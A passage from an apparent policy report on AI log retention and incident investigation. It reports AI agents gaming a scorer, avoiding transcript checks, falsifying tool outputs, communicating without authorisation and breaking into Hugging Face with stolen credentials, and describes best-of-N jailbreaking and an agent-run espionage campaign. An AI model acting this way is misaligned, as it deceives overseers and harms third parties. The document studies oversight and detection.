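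The second example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator could see the flattery in customer conversations, but would need the developer's change logs and training records to determine which change was responsible.

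All three kinds of cause appear in the Hugging Face incident. The clearest contextual factor is that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If difficulty had no effect, that share would have been nearer 22 per cent. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

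OpenAI traces the system factors to training. It reviewed reasoning and actions from millions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one training run behind the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned the model a higher score in training, which reinforced it. The evidence for these findings is in development records that no log of API traffic would contain. It also comes only from OpenAI, because the agreement with the outside investigators excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, as The Decoder reports, and accepts that a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

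The cognitive error was the agents' false belief that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, which they had concluded from reading the paper describing ExploitGym. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but because of this belief they did not simply submit it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the calculated flag would have passed. Much of what followed, including the search for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, came from this mistake. An investigator who could see only the agents' actions would have had trouble guessing it.

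### How far to trust a transcript

The agents' false belief shows how much a reasoning trace can add. It appears in the reasoning of many agents and matches what they did. For example, some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, so that it would not appear in their transcripts. When reasoning and behaviour agree like this across many runs, the trace is reasonably strong evidence of what the agents believed.

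A single reasoning trace is much weaker evidence. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its answer. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, which makes this distortion less likely in its models' traces. If a mandate applied to all frontier developers, some might not follow the same practice.

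The agents' motive is harder to establish from the logs. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. To check, they used software to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

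The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Nearly all the agents expressed both motives, so the disagreement is about which mattered more, and the logs do not firmly settle that.

The record of actions can also be wrong. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool calls that an agent had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have returned SPOOFTEST. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial, though they acknowledge that subtler falsification would have been harder to notice. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the report refers to different runs or a separate set of logs.

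In ordinary API use, even an unaltered log can contain a false report from the customer's software, as with the accounts assistant's email.

### Re-running the event

When several explanations fit the log, an investigator can try to rerun the agent under the same conditions. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure programmes where investigators could use the same model version and software environment and, in severe cases, inspect the model's internals.

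The outside investigators at OpenAI could not test any of their explanations on the model that mattered most, a research model that had broken into another company. After the incident, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the model and restricting access to it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

Having the model might not have been enough to replay the incident. A faithful replay would also need the message board as it stood at each moment, the other thousand or so agents, and the outside websites as they were in July. A customer incident is usually simpler, but the provider would still need the exact model version, which it may have withdrawn, and the deployer's scaffolding and tool data.

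Investigators can often learn more from a less ambitious experiment, in which they run many similar tasks, change one condition and measure how often the behaviour returns. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary runs, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. If this holds up, it is better evidence about a contributing cause than any transcript, because it compares behaviour with and without these safeguards. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself and has an obvious interest in the answer. The result also concerns a general tendency, so it cannot establish why a particular agent acted as it did on 11 July.

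### Automated analysis of long logs

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, which is more than people can read unaided. In practice, the usefulness of a large archive therefore depends on how well software can find the causes of an incident in it.

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well automated methods can trace a failure to its source using logs. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. People marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step the decisive mistake occurred. The best automated method picked the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. The models tested are now well behind the leading ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what current software can do, but they suggest that finding the step where a task went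 wrong is much harder than finding the agent responsible.

Newer evidence comes from the Hugging Face investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI provided free. In the tracing exercise, 93 of 100 messages were matched to the exact step, which shows that this approach can work well when the question has a definite answer in the logs. Tracing is easier than the task in Who&When, because finding the author of a message doesn't require deciding what caused a failure.

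The same software did worse on tasks that required judgement. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found many of them, but missed those by the agent that had started the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they described. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, the investigators also had to consider whether it might be deliberately misleading them. They saw no case of this but were not confident they would have detected one.

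### Estimating who else was affected

Once investigators know how an incident happened, they have to search for other victims. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also used someone's account at the outside storage company and broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI found no sign of damage to the storage company's own systems, and Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised.

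Conclusions about an incident are only as reliable as the records behind them. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for other companies that the agents had attacked on the way to Hugging Face and found no other major ones, but they read the results quickly. The agreed scope excluded attacks unrelated to Hugging Face. The activity missing from the records may well resemble the rest, but nobody can check.

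A wide content log at a provider would help most at this step of a customer incident. Suppose an investigator finds that a web page with planted instructions misled the accounts assistant. A provider with content logs could search for the planted sentence and warn each customer whose agent had received it. Fingerprints would work nearly as well, since the investigator already has the text. With only a metadata log, the provider could at best list the customers who had used the same model and tools that week. A log of flagged traffic would contain only the cases a classifier had already caught. Customers with zero data retention would mostly be missing from the search.

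### Detection delay and the retention period

Investigators cannot take any of these steps if the provider has deleted the records before they start looking. The delay before an investigation starts varies, and it often depends on when someone notices the problem. In a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A person may take months to notice a wrong payment or a leaked file.

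OpenAI's timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent first left a file on a shared server. The alert that started the main response came 90 days later, on 19 July. The table applies three retention periods from earlier sections to those dates, although providers and lawmakers set those periods for other kinds of records.

| Retention period | Earliest day still on record on 19 July | Early events already deleted |
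|---|---|---|
| 30 days (usual limit for OpenAI's and Anthropic's API customers) | 19 June | First file (20 April), first message (12 May), first use of the server to reach outside sites (26 May) |
| 55 days (Gemini API) | 25 May | First file and first message |
| 6 months (minimum for event logs under the EU's AI Act) | 19 January | None |

Thirty days of logs would have been enough to investigate the attack itself, since the agents set up the second message board only 11 days before the alert. Earlier events matter for finding the cause, because OpenAI's explanation relies on what the research model learned while an earlier message board was in use, a period that began in May.

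A short retention period can also run out during the investigation. Without an order to stop deletion, a 30-day limit would have erased the records of 11 July on 10 August, five days before the outside investigators received the fuller set of transcripts. Any duty to retain logs therefore needs a rule that suspends deletion once an investigation begins.

Such a rule needs a clear starting point, and this case has several candidates. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert followed on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could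 have led to a faster response. A 30-day log frozen on 26 May would have reached back to 26 April and saved nearly everything. If the law starts the clock only when a company "learns of an incident", a firm that misreads its alerts will keep less evidence than one that reads them correctly.

In a second case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. If logs were kept for 30 days, the record would have been deleted on 18 July. If they were kept for 55 days, it would have lasted until 12 August, so whether it survived would depend on the day OpenAI found out. Six months of retention would have preserved it until December.

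Those figures apply only if the law required a log. A longer retention period could have preserved the evidence if the agent was working for a customer through the API. But a duty limited to customer API traffic would not have covered an internal run, such as the one in the Hugging Face case, however long the retention period.

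## Detecting misuse across many requests, and who must hold the data

Searching for misuse is harder than investigating an accident, where people know roughly what they are looking for. Software has to pick a few dangerous customers out of ordinary-looking traffic, usually before anyone has reported harm. Providers already check requests one at a time, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The argument for keeping content longer is that these checks miss attacks spread over many requests.

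Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator could have good reasons to ask any of these questions, but a provider that compared the conversations might recognise preparations for a break-in.

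### Patterns that appear only across requests

Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as a reason for keeping data. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each version had a 1 per cent chance of working, 300 versions would produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. A filter that checks each request separately cannot connect the 300 attempts.

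Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials. Requests made with a stolen API key can look just like the customer's own until someone compares them with the customer's normal behavior. OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across accounts, and agents that keep working after a user has told them to stop. The user's instruction to stop and the agent's continued work may be in different requests.

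A provider can detect some of these patterns without keeping content. Shingling, the fingerprinting of short overlapping pieces of text, would let a provider detect many best-of-N attacks without storing the prompts. Metadata would expose some stolen keys, such as one normally used during office hours in Ohio that suddenly makes thousands of calls overnight from another continent. Content matters most when an attacker has divided an operation into harmless-looking steps, because often only their meaning connects them. The same is true when an agent exceeds its instructions, since detecting this requires knowing what the instructions were.

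### How monitoring over a rolling window works

Neither company has explained its detection method in much detail, but any such system must store each exchange, or something computed from it, along with the account and the time. It must then group records that seem to belong together, for instance by account, API key or network address. Software, which may itself be a language model, assesses each group as a whole and raises an alert if the result passes a threshold. If each scan covers the previous 30 days, a scan on 31 July covers 1 to 30 July, and the next day's scan drops 1 July and adds 31 July.

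Grouping requests is difficult when the customer is a deployer. A software firm may send the requests of 5,000 users through one account, so a malicious user's requests are mixed with everyone else's. Anthropic lets deployers attach an identifier for each user, which it says helps it pinpoint violations. Deployers should hash the identifier to protect the user's privacy. The identifier is optional, but without it the provider may be able to act only against the whole firm.

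Attackers can try to avoid detection by working more slowly, spreading their requests over several accounts or companies, or moving part of the work to an open-weight model on their own machines. Longer retention at one provider helps only against slow attackers. Connecting activity at several companies would require them to share information.

### Campaigns reconstructed from a provider's traffic

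*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of a provider piecing together an attack from its own traffic. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent. It labelled the group responsible GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broken into a small number of them.

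The operators had told the model that they worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests, and had broken the attack into small technical tasks. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people intervening at a handful of decision points. A metadata log would have shown that the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Only the content of those requests and responses would have shown the cover story, the targets and the purpose of each step. The report also found that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and this too would have been visible only in the content.

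Most of this has no public confirmation from outside the company. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could have searched for. Several security researchers criticised the lack of indicators. Anthropic also later corrected its first announcement, which had given the speed as thousands of requests per second. The case is good evidence that a provider can connect scattered requests into one operation, but weaker evidence of who was behind it and how much damage they did. If providers had to keep the traffic behind such a finding, an authorised outsider could at least check it later.

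Anthropic did all this before it introduced any special retention rule for its strongest models. Its existing records were therefore enough for this campaign, although nobody knows how many others it missed.

A second case comes from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the operation targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check of a single session could miss both that the work was divided among agents and where the credentials came from. This account also comes from Anthropic, which was promoting a monitoring product when it drew attention to the case in November.

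### Why most alerts would be false

Serious attackers are a tiny share of any provider's customers, which limits even a good detector. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people preparing serious attacks. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
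- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Chance that a flagged account is malicious: 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Only about one alert in 112 identifies real misuse. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each alert, checking them all once takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The reviewers would also have read the conversations of some 10,000 innocent customers to find the 90 who were misusing the model.

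Scanning every day increases the number of innocent accounts flagged. If each scan wrongly flagged a new random 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts, nearly 300,000 would have had at least one false alarm after 30 days. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same accounts repeatedly, because security researchers and biologists ask suspicious-looking questions in their work. The total would be somewhere between 10,000 and 300,000.

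People therefore can't be the first to check the alerts. Suppose a second automated check dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true ones. That would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, which a small team could read in a week or two. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and the second check needs more information than the first one used. A reviewer who has only an account number and the label "cyber" can't tell an authorised security test from an attack. The need for that extra information is probably the best argument for keeping content at least until someone has settled the alert.

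Acting on the first alert without review would be much worse. A provider that suspended every flagged account in the example would cut off about 111 innocent customers for each attacker. A law that required companies to pass every alert to the police would produce the same proportion of false reports.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a false-alarm rate when it announced its new monitoring system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI also said little about how it would handle false positives. Without false-alarm rates, outsiders can't tell whether the share of either system's alerts that are real cases is closer to one in two or one in a hundred.

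### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that data from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be retained for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines covered models as those whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. The rule applies on every platform. Data is then deleted automatically, with the usual exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. By 9 November the list had grown to six models with the addition of versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

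The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn retention on before they could use the new models. Anthropic did not extend the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

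OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software would look for patterns across related interactions, but OpenAI's staff would not have access to the content. OpenAI would receive only a short safety signal giving the type of activity, without the underlying text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* lists Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, citing Bloomberg, and reports that the Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

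The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff posted that the company had been developing something similar with more than 100 customers, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The 30-day requirement would remain, but customers could keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR.

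That temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. It does have conditions: it covers only customers' own internal business applications, the real-time classifiers stay on, and Anthropic can withdraw it at any time. On the most charitable reading, Anthropic considered known companies' internal use safe enough to go without cross-request monitoring for a few months. If so, a mandate could reasonably set different rules for a vetted bank and an anonymous new account.

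### What had shipped by December 2026

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. According to Pogorelec, it is available on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

On Anthropic's platform, the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the company's main interface for conversations with its models. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that it does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. The omission of managed agents matters most, because one stated purpose of EFS is to catch agents that go further than their users intended.

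OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By late November, it listed the feature on a product page as half of a business package called Private Intelligence. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September. Journalists who covered the package in November do not mention one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI published it.

Private Inference, the other half of the package, is at a much earlier stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. It handles requests inside isolated hardware, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them. If it succeeds, any misuse detection will also have to run inside that hardware or on data the customer holds.

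### Who holds the content, the keys and the alerts

| | Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud platform for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer; OpenAI has also been developing an option to store it |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The company storing the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, including where OpenAI stores the data |
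| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer, with details; Anthropic, without content | The customer, in full; OpenAI, category and severity only |
| Who can read flagged content | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer, and OpenAI's staff if the customer shares it |
| Status at the end of November 2026 | In force since 9 June | Public beta | Rollout under way since September |

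In August, Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about what evidence a provider should hold. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports comments by Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's arrangement for the customers who qualify. Each part of EFS is optional, so a firm can store its own data and still let Anthropic's staff review what the software flags.

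Under both designs, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, software written or supplied by the AI company still has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the data is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how its software would do this without giving employees access to the data, and neither had published an independent audit.

Anthropic has since given a partial answer. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The customer then has to trust both the cloud company and Anthropic's code.

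Sources seem to conflict on what the customer's own staff can read. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that an EFS alert, called a Safety Case, lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and that the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both could be true if reviewers use the identifiers to find the same conversations in the customer's own application logs. In that case, a customer that keeps no such logs might receive an alert it can't investigate, unless Anthropic provides another way to open the records.

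OpenAI's design has a related weakness. Its staff use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal by sharing the relevant content, but an innocent customer may be unable to share it, for example because it contains a client's legal advice. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such architectures.

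### When the customer is the suspect

Customer-held logs work best when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's API key, the bank wants to catch the thief and can check at once whether the activity was its own. Its staff may also be allowed to read material that outsiders cannot, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They know which security tests the bank has authorised, so they can dismiss many false alarms in a minute. At the 0.1 per cent rate in the earlier example, a bank with 20,000 innocent users would get about 20 false alarms from each scan, which is manageable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. A small company may have nobody to review the alerts.

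A dishonest employee is a harder case. A firm's security team can investigate a trader or a laboratory technician, and many large firms already monitor staff for this risk. The arrangement fails if the suspect is on the security team, or is an administrator who can delete the stored records or destroy the keys. Ordinary separation of duties would help by ensuring that the people who receive the alerts cannot delete the data.

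When the customer is a company suspected of misuse, the alert goes to the suspects themselves. Suppose a firm's managers are using a model to break into a competitor's systems. The monitoring software flags the activity and sends the firm a Safety Case, and the managers can report back that it was an authorised test. Anthropic knows that an alert occurred but can't read the transcripts to check, and OpenAI would be in the same position under its own design. Either company could suspend the account on suspicion but couldn't give a public authority the evidence, and the customer might delete it before the authority asked for it.

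Eligibility checks reduce this risk, since a group like GTG-1002 would struggle to qualify as an approved business customer. But it could steal an approved customer's API key or use an approved deployer's product. In the second case, the suspect is the deployer's customer, and the deployer may be reluctant to investigate people who pay it.

Separate storage may also make it harder to connect activity across customers. If an attacker uses keys stolen from three companies, each company's storage contains only part of the operation. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to detect patterns across accounts, but neither announcement makes clear whether the software can compare different customers' content. If it can't, the provider would have only metadata and a few short alerts, and GTG-1002 might have been much harder to reconstruct from those.

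Customer-held logs, as sold in late 2026, mainly help companies that want to police themselves. A mandate that allowed them would need to require safeguards that commercial products can omit. The customer should be unable to delete records before the retention period ends. The provider could keep a fingerprint of each record, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the content. For the most serious categories of misuse, someone other than the customer would have to learn of the alert and be able to preserve the evidence, under whatever legal process governs access by courts and regulators. With these safeguards, customer-held logs could serve public oversight reasonably well.

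### Thirty days or years

The companies' own arguments for cross-request detection concern short periods. Douglas argued that anomalous activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic refers to storing data for a "meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security notes, never argues for 30 days in particular. The announcement also doesn't give the length of the rolling window the software examines, which could be shorter than the storage period.

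A longer window makes slow attacks easier to find. If an attacker makes one revealing request a week, a 30-day window contains four or five of them and a one-year window contains 52. But working that slowly also makes the attack harder, because software vendors fix vulnerabilities and companies replace stolen passwords in the meantime.

Longer windows also flag more innocent people. Suppose, in Houze's example, that an ordinary network engineer has a 5 per cent chance each month of asking about a software weakness, and the same chance for remote access and for detection tools. If the three are independent, the chance of asking about all of them is 1 in 8,000 over one month and almost 1 in 10 over a year. Among 100,000 such engineers, a rule that flags the combination would produce about 12 false alarms with a one-month window and about 9,700 with a one-year window. A real detector would also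 use the order, timing and wording of the questions, but it would still need a stricter threshold over a year than over a month.

Where longer retention is useful, providers need not keep complete conversations. As Gogia put it, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time, and that something can be a classifier score or a fingerprint. Anthropic's ordinary terms already allow the company to keep classifier scores for longer than the flagged content. A provider could use the scores to notice an account returning to the same dangerous subject every few months, and keep the text only for exchanges that had triggered an alert.

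Keeping full content for years would help with searches of past traffic. If a provider learns in December about a technique that attackers have used since January, it can look for earlier victims only in records it still has. The same applies when police identify a suspect and want to know what that person asked a model a year earlier. Such searches usually depend on a lead from somewhere else. Neither company has published evidence that automated detection improves when it can read more than about a month of traffic, so the case for keeping everyone's content for years has to rest on these searches and on accidents discovered late.

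## What the logs reveal about people and what privacy law allows

Almost everyone in an archive of model conversations would be there for using an ordinary product. The archive would contain far more about them than the records that older retention laws cover. A telephone record shows that a woman rang a clinic for twelve minutes, and a bank record shows that she paid it $200. If she asks a chatbot to explain her test results, a content log contains the results, the medicines she takes, the question she was too embarrassed to ask her doctor, and perhaps unsent drafts of a message to her husband.

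Logs also contain information about people who may never have used the model, such as a user's husband. A manager who wants help with a dismissal types in the employee's sick leave, and a tenant uploads the landlord's letters. Companies expose their own secrets as well. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. API traffic can expose more, because an agent forwards whole files and database rows. An accounts assistant, for example, sends the provider details of suppliers who have no relationship with the provider.

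### Sensitive content in real conversations

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak, More and colleagues, 2024) examines personal disclosures in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Users had agreed to share their chats in return for free use of OpenAI's models through a website that connected to the API, so a logging duty would cover records of this kind. Personal identifiers appeared in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code, though neither sounds like an intimate use. Software that searches for names and numbers missed much of the sensitive material, such as detailed sexual preferences and drug habits. These users knew that researchers would collect their chats, so people who expect privacy may well disclose more.

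*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a large sample of consumer messages so that no researcher had to read them. About 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 5.7 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so these shares come to roughly 340 million and 1 billion messages a week. Because the health category also covers fitness and beauty, its share is at best an upper limit for medical questions. OpenAI separately estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

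API traffic contains more code and business documents than consumer ChatGPT traffic does, so its share of intimate material is probably lower. But companion apps and medical services also run on APIs, so a law covering all API traffic would cover them too.

### Re-identification after names are removed

Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because a few ordinary facts together quickly narrow down who the user could be. Suppose a log shows that the user is a nurse in a city of 200,000 people, where 1 person in 100 is a nurse. That leaves 2,000 people. If she has an illness that affects 1 person in 300, about seven remain, and if she also mentions that she is getting divorced, as 1 in 10 are, the expected number falls below one. These rates are invented and real traits are not independent, but a long conversation can easily contain twenty such facts.

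In 2006 AOL, an internet company, released 20 million search queries from about 650,000 users, having replaced their names with numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. Identifying her took the reporters time, and the need for such effort used to give people real protection from being identified.

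Software now does much of the work of identifying people from anonymized text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to commercially available models that could search the web. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names.

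Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues tested the idea at larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by matching pseudonymous online profiles to other profiles of the same people. Their software extracted identifying details, searched for candidates, and had a model compare the best ones. In the most favourable setting, it found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The study used public posts, and private conversations would probably contain more clues.

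Sidhu and colleagues, who want better incident monitoring, accept that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes. If the log links an account's conversations, keeping it longer increases those concerns, because each month adds more facts about the same person. Removing the links would protect people better, but investigators need them to connect related requests.

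### Whether people hold back

People may avoid a subject because they think someone could later read what they wrote. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it can occur even if nobody reads the log.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. Most of the readers who stayed away presumably had innocent reasons to look. But they were reacting to news that a spy agency was watching, which is more alarming than a rule requiring companies to keep records.

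More relevant evidence comes from Germany, where the polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people in 2008 on a new law that made telephone companies keep call records for six months. About half said the law would probably stop them from contacting a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug clinic by telephone or email, and 11 per cent said they had already held back on some occasion. Campaigners against the law helped to commission the survey. The 11 per cent figure is probably more informative, because what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do.

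Logging could have a smaller effect on AI use, because many people already assume that companies keep their chats. But it could also discourage people from having the conversations they most need, such as when they are suicidal.

### The preservation order in the New York Times case

For 136 days in 2025, a copyright lawsuit put OpenAI under something close to a general logging mandate. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past outputs as evidence that the system reproduced their work, and OpenAI was deleting some of those outputs.

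In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In her order of 13 May, she noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without a court order (Wang, 2025). She therefore directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

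OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it had kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. In her second order in *In re OpenAI* (2025), three days later, Wang gave the example of a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more often than others, the surviving chats will understate the copying. The same reasoning applies to a safety investigation, because the people with most to hide have the strongest reason to delete. If a logging mandate honoured every deletion request, investigators would lose the records they most needed.

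The order was broad, but it had gaps. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer, set out which services it covered:

| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API traffic without zero data retention | API traffic with zero data retention |

The preservation order did not affect traffic under zero data retention because OpenAI stored none of it. A logging statute could go further by requiring a company to create records it would not otherwise keep.

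Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang, rejected OpenAI's objections. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings. A user who tried to join the case called the order a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the user's request and that description in June 2025. Her view of the description was reasonable, since the data stayed with OpenAI and no government agency received it.

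OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Accounts associated with nearly 90 listed web domains, most of them small news sites, remain subject to preservation wherever their users are.

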